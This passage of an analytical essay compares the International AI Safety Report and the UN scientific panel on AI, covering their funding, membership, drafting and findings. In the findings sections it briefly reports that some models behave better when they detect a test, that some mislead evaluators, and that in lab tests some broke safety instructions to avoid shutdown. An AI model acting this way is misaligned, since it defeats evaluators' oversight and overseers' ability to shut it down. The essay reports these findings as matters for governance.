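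In his second entry, Seoighe said later editions should assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and cover regulatory as well as technical ways of limiting harm. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

The contents pages of the two full reports list no section for dissenting views, but contributors wrote in the first that they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major", without saying who held which view. Only the panel has the right to register a dissent. Writers and senior advisers have no equivalent place to record theirs, even though the writers usually know the evidence best.

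For the second report, Bengio tried another way of showing the range of opinion. He presented specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions. According to the summary, progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This gives planners a reason to prepare for all three possibilities but doesn't help them decide which to prioritize.

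### Why the yearly report needed updates

The series has produced five main publications.

| Date | Publication | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | AI summit in Seoul |
| January 2025 | First full report | AI summit in Paris |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | Capabilities and what they imply for risks |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
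| February 2026 | Second full report | AI summit in New Delhi |

The first full report was partly out of date when it came out. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. On one test of abstract reasoning, it achieved a breakthrough that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. The text was already finished, so Bengio added a chair's note at the front, asking readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote the risk assessments.

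The first of the shorter reports, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, came nine months later. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". They reported that the best models could solve about 40% of the problems in a standard set of real programming tasks in late 2024, and more than 60% by the following summer. Within a year, the length of task that leading systems could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes of a skilled person's work to more than two hours.

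The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* came a month after the first and covered what developers and governments were doing about the risks. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

The ozone panels also published supplements, but they had years between editions, while the AI report's writers have months. They seem to save some of that time through lighter review. The first update lists five outside experts who commented, the second lists three, and neither lists any companies or civil society groups as reviewers. That tradeoff is reasonable for a summary of recent test scores, but riskier for a judgement about danger, where an early mistake could be repeated in the next full report.

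### Who pays, and who stayed away

The report depends heavily on one government. The UK's science ministry, DSIT, has contracted Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, to deliver the 2025/2026 edition, and the Crown owns the copyright. The secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Nine of the institute's staff and five people at Mila ran the secretariat for the 2026 report.

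Britain presented its hosting of the secretariat as temporary. In January 2025 DSIT promised to keep providing it until governments agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". A year later it was still in the same institute, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

Bengio has written that the British government's agreement to give the scientists complete independence was important to him, and nothing in the published record suggests that the government broke it. But the secretariat advises him on the choice of writers, coordinates edits and helps make the text suitable for policymakers, so civil servants work close to the drafting. The more immediate risk is that the report's single funder could lose interest, and unlike the ozone panels, the report has no treaty to keep it going.

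The United States took part at first and then withdrew its support. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the interim report and the first full report. In July 2025 the British list of panel members still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. The 2026 report lists no US representative. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. They gave no public reason, and it is unclear whether they objected to the contents or to international efforts of this kind. The report came out a month after Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

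No other country dropped out. Australia and the Philippines had empty seats in July 2025, but both had filled them by publication. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, as the country's nominee.

The report did not need American consent, so the American refusal could not delay or weaken the text. Several of the largest American developers still reviewed the draft. But the refusal reduced the report's legitimacy, which matters because those companies answer first to American law. An official in Washington can now treat the report as a foreign document more easily than when a colleague from the Commerce Department was on the panel.

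Descriptions of the report tend to overstate its backing. A think-tank summary, Fattahi's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), describes it as "backed by over 30 countries". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a page on Bengio's website, puts the number at 29 nations, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. Nominating an adviser is also a much smaller commitment than endorsing the report's conclusions.

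### What the summits did with the findings

Each full report came out shortly before a summit so that ministers would have it for their discussions. In a joint foreword to the first, the British and French ministers wrote that it laid the foundation for important discussions in Paris in February 2025. Officials presented it there, with the executive summary translated into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Having the same evidence did not bring the governments to a common position. Britain, which had commissioned the report, declined to sign the summit's declaration, as did the United States.

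In New Delhi a year later, the host's interests differed from the writers'. In his foreword to the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called safety and security critical priorities, but he also wrote that for India and the global South safety was closely tied to inclusion, and asked for fair access to computing power and data. At the summit he sought as many signatures as possible for a declaration and hoped for more than 80 countries, according to Common Dreams, an American news site. The United States opposed global governance of AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also told the summit that policy could not rest on guesswork, but he recommended the new UN AI panel as the source of facts.

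The report's timing made it visible, but no delegate had to answer a question that required it, and it is hard to identify a decision at either summit that depended on it. Unlike the meetings of the ozone treaty's parties, the AI summits produce only voluntary declarations, which a minister can sign or refuse without having read any evidence.

Researchers have made more definite use of the report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* took many of its proposals from the report and from other recent reviews of research needs. This is modest evidence of influence, since Bengio and three of the 2026 report's senior advisers sat on the Consensus's steering committee.

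### Too narrow, or too gloomy?

The scope has changed twice. In his note on the interim report, Bengio said he wanted the next edition to cover in more detail the environment and the "AI divide", which keeps people in some countries from enjoying AI's benefits. The first full report had sections on both, as well as on bias, privacy and copyright. It was 229 pages long, excluding references.

The second report has 156 pages before the references and omits most of those sections. Bengio narrowed it to "emerging risks", which he defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The report still covers the effects on jobs and adds a section on human autonomy. He said he narrowed the scope because uncertainty is high at the frontier, which makes careful analysis especially valuable there, and because a narrower report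 would complement the work of others, including the UN AI panel.

The second reason is a good one in the long run, because two panels writing about everything would waste the time of scarce reviewers. At the time, though, the 2026 report left subjects to a panel that the UN had appointed only in the month the report came out. The panel published nothing on those subjects until July.

The narrowing also moved the report further from what Seoighe had asked for, and from what many poorer countries want to know. A government with few AI researchers and little computing power may care more about access than about how the most advanced models behave. The chapter most relevant to such a government, on the global divide in research and development, was missing from the edition written for the first summit in the global South. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed in much the same way, though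 the AI report's scope was at least chosen after wide consultation.

Seoighe's complaint about tone is harder to settle. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that AI brings benefits but does not try to assess them in full. It argues that people can enjoy the benefits safely only if someone manages the risks. That justifies studying the risks, but a reader deciding whether to restrict a technology also needs to know what benefits would be lost, so the report can inform only part of that decision.

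### The chair's known views

On 23 September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. Hinton, who shares these fears, is a senior adviser to the report. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, dismisses such fears as nonsense and is not among the report's contributors.

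Terry's rule of 1962 would have barred Bengio from even a staff post. The IPCC would instead balance him with people who hold other opinions, and Bengio has done this to some extent. Sayash Kapoor, a writer of the 2026 report, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. Acemoglu expects AI's economic effects to be much smaller than most of the industry does.

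Bengio is also scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. A finding that existing safeguards are inadequate would strengthen LawZero's case for funding. The reports list the affiliation beside his name, so readers can take it into account, and he has no obvious way to profit personally.

The report's text is the best evidence that Bengio's colleagues restrain him, or that he restrains himself. The October 2025 update included two points that a campaigner would have left out. It described research suggesting that the latest models might depend on sophisticated pattern-matching rather than true reasoning, and it noted that the evidence of models misleading their evaluators came mainly from laboratory settings. The contrast with his speech to the Security Council means less than it seems to, because the speech was about incidents that had happened since the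 update.

This answers the charge that the report merely repeats its chair's opinions, but a suspicious reader may still distrust it because Bengio chose the sceptics and could overrule them. A second chair with different public views would have been a stronger safeguard. Bengio is now one of two co-chairs of the UN AI panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), so people who distrust the report because of him have a reason to distrust that panel too.

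## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, whereas the AI Safety Report depends on a contract with one government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with someone from a developing country. Governments can't approve or edit what the panel writes, but they wrote its terms and voted on its members, and from September 2027 they may decide whether it continues.

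### From a promise to a resolution

The panel began as a recommendation from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. In September 2024, governments agreed to create the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings where governments, companies and others would discuss policy. The agreement was part of the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future. Pairing the panel with the Dialogue resembles Terry's two phases of 1962, except that both run every year.

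Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the details. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the outcome as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. Two earlier drafts with the same title, the second revision and the fourth (dated 17 July), show how the terms changed during the talks.

| Provision | Second revision | Fourth revision | Final resolution |
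|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates' conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| UN employees | May serve | May not serve | May not serve |
| Governments' nominations | "Due consideration", along with other nominations | No mention | "Due consideration" |
| Briefings to the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
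| Voluntary gifts | No duty to publish them | Must be public | Must be public |
| What follows the dialogues | A chapter in a later UN review | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

Most of the changes made the panel harder for any one interest to capture. If the terms had only encouraged disclosure, a candidate with shares in an AI company could have chosen not to disclose them. Under the limit on nationality, which was added last, US and Chinese nationals together can hold at most four of the 40 seats. This matters a good deal because the field is so concentrated. According to the panel's later figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%.

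A late change gave governments back some influence. The July draft did not mention government nominations, but the final text required the Secretary-General to consider them when he drew up his list, though it did not guarantee any government a seat.

The negotiators also weakened the plan for using the panel's work. Under the July draft, governments would have negotiated a declaration on priorities for international AI governance, but in the final version the chairs of the 2027 dialogue hold consultations instead. Unlike the ozone panels, the UN panel reports to a meeting that has no treaty to revise.

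### What the panel may and may not do

Under the resolution, the 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. They must issue one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter thematic briefs. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The panel is not allowed to deal with military uses of AI, and it gave this as its reason for leaving autonomous weapons out of its first report. This limit is hard to apply because an AI system that finds flaws in software is useful to both armies and criminal gangs. The panel covers only the criminal use, so governments get an assessment of cyberattacks that leaves out the attackers with the most resources.

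The resolution gave the panel no new budget, so the UN Secretariat must support it "within existing resources" and donations cover the rest. In the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. The list includes no AI companies and does not give amounts. All three governments have citizens on the panel. Funding from four donors is safer than relying on one, as the AI Safety Report does, but none of the four has to give again. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for the panel to meet in person.

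The panel's future is also uncertain. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms during the session that opens in September 2027, probably a few months after the first full report and well before the members' terms end in February 2029. Governments that dislike the report cannot change its text, but they could let the panel lapse.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The UN invited applications and received more than 2,600. Two UN agencies (the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO) and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, then recommended 40 names.

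The United States insisted on a recorded vote, and member states approved the list 117 to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. European and Asian allies of the United States voted for the list, as did Russia and China. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US mission, objected that the panel went well beyond the UN's remit and expertise. She added that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate."

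Ukraine's objection was narrower. Particle.news reports that Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. Delegates could act on a concern about one nominee's independence only by abstaining or voting against all 40 names.

Uruguay replied to the United States on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay welcomed the list and said the group had always wanted a transparent, merit-based selection with a range of regions and academic fields. Guterres argued that the panel would let all countries take part in the debate as equals, whatever their technological capacity.

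Lovelace's charge of dictation does not fit the panel well, since the panel is not allowed to recommend policy. The United States had also let the Assembly adopt the panel's terms by consensus six months earlier. But the same resolution created the dialogue on governance, so an opponent of any UN role in AI had reason to object to both. The panel later made her case a little stronger. In its report, it wrote that it starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" on risks of this scale, a premise that the United States disputes and that an assessment of AI research did not need.

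Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are on the panel despite the American vote. They don't represent their government, so it has no seat there to give up, whereas it had one on the AI Safety Report's advisory panel.

### Who the members are

The 40 members have 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight are from African countries, and almost half are women. Many are computer scientists, but the panel also includes physicists, doctors, economists and a philosopher. The co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

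As with the IPCC's authors, nationality can be a poor guide to where someone works. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia have both taught at Princeton University in New Jersey. They presumably still bring knowledge that other Princeton professors lack, but the panel's members are spread more evenly by nationality than by workplace.

Several members have worked for large technology companies. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, Silvio Savarese has been chief scientist at Salesforce, and Joëlle Barral has led research at Google DeepMind. In June 2026 the EU asked the co-chairs how they managed conflicts of interest, given that "many members" had ties to major technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal discussions, according to an automatic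 transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

Ressa answered that members continually update their disclosures, and that the panel has confidentiality arrangements and strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. Members are also "experts on mission", a UN status that required them to promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. These rules address outside pressure, but they do less to stop members from favoring an employer whose preferences they already know.

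The resolution assigns nobody to judge the disclosures and includes no procedure for handling a member's conflict of interest. The IPCC has a committee for this. Outsiders can't easily judge conflicts either, because the panel's report lists its members by nationality and leaves out their employers.

Including people from industry on the panel is as defensible as it was in the ozone assessments, because companies hold much of the knowledge about how the most advanced systems behave. But one of the panel's main subjects is whether those companies have too much power, so readers of that chapter should be able to see who wrote it.

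### A report in three months

The panel first met in March 2026 and had to present something in Geneva in early July. Its members ranked the subjects they felt best able to cover and divided into seven working groups. Each group had a volunteer to keep it on schedule, and any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. The members settled the structure at a three-day meeting in Madrid in April. After that, an editorial team with at least one person from each group met weekly. The members held more than 60 online meetings, and Ressa said the writing itself took about a month and a half.

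In Madrid, the panel's members also discussed what to do if one member's objection to a conclusion stalled the whole report. They agreed that each member would read the final text and either sign off on it or have their disagreement recorded at the end. No member could veto a statement that most of the others supported. According to Bengio, no one recorded a disagreement.

This is a better arrangement than the 1964 committee's rule of unanimity. It also gives every author a right that the AI Safety Report gives only to its government-nominated advisers. Its first use is weak evidence of how well it works, though, because the members had known each other for three months and faced a fixed deadline and a launch date, which gave them strong reasons to let a doubtful sentence pass.

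The co-chairs have described the panel's agreement differently. Bengio told the Assembly that the members sometimes limited themselves to statements supported by "a sufficient majority". At the launch on 1 July, Ressa called the report's contents "the minimum we all agree on", according to UN Transcripts. The panel's disclaimer says that the report represents "a broad consensus" and that members need not endorse every point. The disclaimer is more reliable than either co-chair's description because the members signed it.

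Ressa also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree will move towards the centre and demand the most evidence for the most alarming claims. The history of sea-level estimates supports her argument. But a consensus rule keeps out exaggeration only if members check one another's claims, and this panel's members did not have time to do that.

No government approved the text. The panel planned to consult outside experts widely only after publication, so the preliminary report had less outside scrutiny than the AI Safety Report. The panel had summarised other people's studies, and nobody outside it had yet verified the summary. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, nevertheless said in a United Nations statement (2026) that the realities the report describes were now "independently verified".

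An outside reader would probably have caught several slips. In the executive summary, the panel wrote that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives a figure of roughly 60%, starts from 1940 and covers only the United States. The panel also reported that Mozilla's rate of fixing security flaws in its Firefox browser rose by 1,000%, but the accompanying figures, an increase from 20 to 30 fixes a month to 423, imply a rise of at least 1,300%. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where the panel must have meant "unanimous".

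None of these mistakes is as serious as the IPCC's error about when the Himalayan glaciers would disappear. Mistakes like the first tend to be repeated, however, because a minister is more likely to quote the summary than to look up the chapter.

The secretariat staff who helped with the text included three people from the UN's university, who handled editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs, mostly from UN agencies. The three editors answered to the panel on content. In June the British delegate asked how members and non-members had divided the drafting, and whether the panel would publish its method. Ressa answered in general terms that the drafting was collective and that any member could challenge wording or add evidence.

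### What the panel found

The panel's first finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The figures ran only to May, which Ressa said at the launch already felt like a while ago.

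Measurement lags partly because developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the results that governments see. Some models can also detect a test and behave better during it than afterwards. The panel concluded that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is growing. In laboratory tests, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

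The panel also found that a few firms in a few countries build the most advanced systems. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models. The panel argued that access to these systems does not make a country an equal partner, because a government that depends on foreign models has little say over their safeguards or how well they suit local needs.

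Language is the clearest example. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and AI works well in only a small fraction of them. When a message telling patients that they had received intravenous antibiotics was machine-translated into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, "antibiotics" became "insecticides". A health ministry could act on a finding like this without waiting for agreement about the long-term future of AI.

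The panel was more positive about systems built for a single task, provided that the surrounding institutions work. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the benefit depended on an existing network of clinics that treated those who needed it. The panel also described a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice, and students with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127% better. On a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had had no AI, but the hints largely prevented this harm for students with the tutoring version.

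The panel reported mixed results on jobs. American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had seen a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel took this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That is possible, but the two studies also looked at different groups of workers, which may explain some of the contrast.

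Unlike the IPCC, the panel used no fixed scale for confidence. It stated that AI had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which anyone can check in a public database. It stated just as flatly that AI tools had improved the monitoring of conflicts between people and wildlife by 65%, a figure from one paper. Readers can follow the references, but an official with little time can't tell which numbers a second study would confirm.

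### Where the evidence ran out

The panel listed seven areas in which it could not draw confident conclusions.

| Area | What remains unclear |
|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether gains on single tasks will add up across an economy |
| Jobs | What the overall effect will be, and whether new work will be good work |
| Chemical and biological misuse | How far AI really helps non-state groups to cause harm |
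| Environment | The full cost in energy, water, minerals and waste, for lack of common standards |
| Supply chain | The full impact of AI, from mining to the disposal of hardware |
| Governance | Whether the rules and codes now in use work |
| People and societies | How effects on individuals build up into effects on a society |

The list is one of the most useful parts of the report because research funders can act on it directly. It also shows how far apart forecasts still are. Some economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output grows tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel reported a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters that gave a middle estimate for the United States, but did not choose between the forecasts itself. The survey found that respondents disagreed much more about how the economy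 would absorb AI than about how fast AI would advance.

The gap on governance is the most awkward for the UN. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that their effects are rarely measured. It could therefore tell governments little about which ones work, just as they were about to meet in Geneva to discuss which to use.

### Recommendations by another name

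In June many governments asked the panel for recommendations as well as facts. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped the report's recommendations would be practical. India's ambassador, by contrast, urged the panel to keep to the mandate that governments had agreed (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

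Bengio sided with India, saying that a panel that made recommendations would quickly become politicised and find it harder to stick to the evidence. At the launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP suggested that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and pointed to the political fights over the IPCC's summaries. People who had seen those fights had advised the panel to keep truth and preferences clearly separate.

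The separation has a drawback. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera reminded the co-chairs that the US government had just restored access to two Anthropic models after withdrawing it, and asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role. The panel could have compared several designs for such a body without choosing one, as the ozone panels did with controls on chemicals. This would have stayed within its mandate and given governments something to negotiate over.

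The panel did not keep the two apart as cleanly as Bengio said. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and that the most urgent change in governance was to regulate the design of persuasive systems and not only their output. It called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, and suggested that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, might help poorer countries. These ideas may be good, but a UN panel that favours a UN platform and the Secretary-General's fund is easy to criticise, and the report gave no evidence comparing either with the alternatives.

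The panel was more cautious about naming countries in its account of AI and elections. It described robocalls that used a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" to discourage people from voting in a primary, without saying this happened in the United States. Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election, appears only in a footnote. Governments had no power to delete these names, so the members or their editors presumably chose to leave them out of the text. Removing line-by-line approval evidently does not end the kind of self-censorship that IPCC authors practise, at least in a body that answers to the General Assembly.

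### Geneva and the 2027 report

The panel published its report five days before the first Global Dialogue, which took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. South Korea's delegate had asked for the report in advance so that delegations could prepare, but five days gave ministries little time to digest 58 pages on topics from chip factories to children's toys. More than 30 of the panel's members planned to attend and answer questions, which probably helped small delegations more than an earlier copy would have.

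Press coverage of the launch focused mainly on urgency and the concentration of power. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reported first that the chance to write common rules is closing and that two countries hold about 90% of the computing power. Guterres added his own advice to governments, "Do not wait", which the panel's mandate would not have allowed it to give. The panel's message and his came from the same stage on the same morning, and many readers will not have separated them.

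Governments had given the panel a warm but not uniform reception in June. Delegates from about 35 countries and groups spoke, none from the United States. India asked the panel to give as much attention to opportunities as to risks, and Russia wanted it to focus on the interests of the "global majority". France urged it not to be afraid to sound the alarm. These requests are hard to satisfy in one document, and they suggest that governments will judge the panel partly by how it balances its subjects.

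Estonia and El Salvador chaired the Geneva meeting and had to write a summary of the discussion. The resolution leaves any attempt to agree on common priorities to the chairs of the second dialogue, in New York in 2027. The panel's first full report therefore has a better chance of affecting a decision than the preliminary one had.

Before then, the panel plans to issue thematic briefs. Its list starts with the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work, and may extend to space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. The EU had suggested nine subjects. The panel's plans clearly include two of them, the environment and children, but not education, labour markets or cybersecurity. The panel is free to choose its own subjects, which protects its independence. But labour is one of the areas where it found the weakest evidence, and delegates from poorer countries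 asked some of their most specific questions about it. Bangladesh, for example, asked about garment workers and freelancers.

Bengio said that the panel might also set up a way to consult experts and others outside it for the 2027 report. This would be the most valuable change it could make. A year is long enough for one proper round of outside review, and the panel could publish the comments and its replies, which the AI Safety Report does not do.

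### Two reports that share a chair

Britain pays for the AI Safety Report, and in June the British delegate asked how the UN panel would avoid duplicating it. Ressa replied that the panel had relied on the report's synthesis of impacts and risks and had cited it. The panel's reference list includes the report twice, under separate numbers.

The UN panel takes several of its central claims from the AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, including the evidence dilemma, the dependence of safety on developers' goodwill, and the difficulty of controlling open models once they are public. Agreement between the two reports on these points is therefore not independent confirmation. Bengio led both panels, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, have been senior advisers to the AI Safety Report.

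Some sharing is sensible, because if two AI panels contradicted each other over definitions, interested parties could pick the report they liked, as they could with the early ozone reports. But ozone scientists combined their reports only after several groups had examined the evidence separately. The AI panels began combining their work early, and an error in the AI Safety Report could pass into the UN's report and return to the AI Safety Report a year later with the authority of both.

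The two bodies differ more in how they work than in what they conclude about risk. Bengio makes the final decisions on the AI Safety Report, but on the UN panel he is one of 40 members and shares the chair with an expert in journalism and disinformation. The UN panel also covers farming, schools, languages and children's rights, which the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report mostly leaves out. The panel had no comparable recent synthesis to draw on for these subjects, so its own judgement matters most there.

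They can also reach different readers. An official in Washington who rejects any UN role in AI may still use a report that American companies reviewed. A minister in Nairobi or Dhaka may pay more attention to a panel appointed by the General Assembly than to one with its secretariat in a British government institute. This is a good reason to keep both, provided the UN panel checks the claims it borrows before repeating them.

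## What is harder about assessing AI

People were asking for "an IPCC for AI" before either of the AI bodies existed. Many of them wanted a body with the IPCC's reputation, but not one run by governments, as the IPCC is.

In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus and named the IPCC, the biodiversity panel and the ozone science panel as possible models. That October, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) brought the idea to a wider public. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, and his co-author, Eric Schmidt, had run Google. They wanted researchers to lead the panel, "rather than political appointees or diplomats", and expected it to be cheap to run. They noted that the IPCC does no research of its own, but did not mention that governments approve its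 summaries line by line. The panel they described is closer to the ozone science panel than to the IPCC.

Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The panel would deal only with safety and security, have no power to regulate, and help to produce measurements where none existed. It would also protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel able to share detailed information. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was one of the seven authors. Support from such people might help a panel gain access, but it also meant that people whose products the panel would judge were drafting its rules, much as the Tobacco Institute had in 1962.

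### Objections and a plan for two reports

Critics answered within weeks. Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) called the IPCC a "debate-ender" and predicted that an AI version would amplify the most frightening voices. Jessica Melugin made a fuller case in *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and by Fox News. She argued that the IPCC's summaries sensationalise the science, that China and the EU would not treat American companies impartially, and that no committee can gather the knowledge scattered among engineers, users and entrepreneurs.

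Her first argument is weak, because climate assessments have understated effects more often than exaggerated them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants had the opposite worry. They liked how the IPCC draws on many independently built models, but noted that governments had pressed it towards low estimates of risk. They expected AI developers, who have money and national prestige at stake, to press an AI panel in the same direction.

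Melugin was more accurate about rivalry, since the United States later refused to back the 2026 AI Safety Report and voted against the UN panel's members. Her point about scattered knowledge is mainly an objection to central planning, which neither AI body attempts, but it still matters for a panel that depends on companies for its evidence.

The search for a single global institution had "faded" by March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). That August, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) explained why one body could not do everything. Including more countries makes a panel slower. Covering more subjects wins support from governments that care about AI's benefits, but gives everyone more to disagree about. Insisting on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest evidence, much of which companies hold.

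Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, from a permanent home outside the UN. Pouget and colleagues also rated three possible hosts for the narrower report.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusion |
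|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The "strong" rating in the first row now looks too generous. The rating was based on the network being small, friendly and technical, but the United States, one of its friendly members, has since turned against this kind of work.

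Governments followed only half of the plan. There are two reports, and the UN's is the broader one, but scientists write it every year and governments do not sign off on it. This is more like the UN's committee on radiation, which reports to the General Assembly without government approval. Pouget and colleagues had thought this model less suitable for AI, because radiation science is stable and the committee avoids economic questions. They feared that a UN report led by scientists would understate the risks and still fail to win governments' commitment. The fear about risks has not come true so far, since the UN panel's executive summary warns of possible "catastrophic outcomes". The fear about commitment may have, because no government has agreed to the text.

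Others kept proposing alternatives. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, took up the recommendations that the UN panel cover benefits and involve policymakers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, take on that role, using the IPCC's process as a guide. When the UN panel published its first report, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), by Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, contrasted the panel's 40 researchers from many regions with a recent G7 meeting of leaders and technology executives.

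Any AI panel, whoever controls it, has to work with weaker evidence than there was on smoking or ozone. Trager (2024) pointed out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that there is little scientific research on advanced AI to assess.

### Findings that go out of date

In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited research on the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has been doubling every four to seven months. The table applies the slower rate to each panel's reporting cycle.

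| Panel | Time between reports | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| The two AI bodies | 1 year | About 3 times |
| Ozone assessments | Up to 4 years | About 116 times |
| IPCC | 5 to 7 years | About 380 to 4,100 times |

The lower rows only extend the trend and are not forecasts, since nobody knows whether it will last that long. But even a yearly report has trouble keeping up, because task length grows eightfold in a year at the faster rate.

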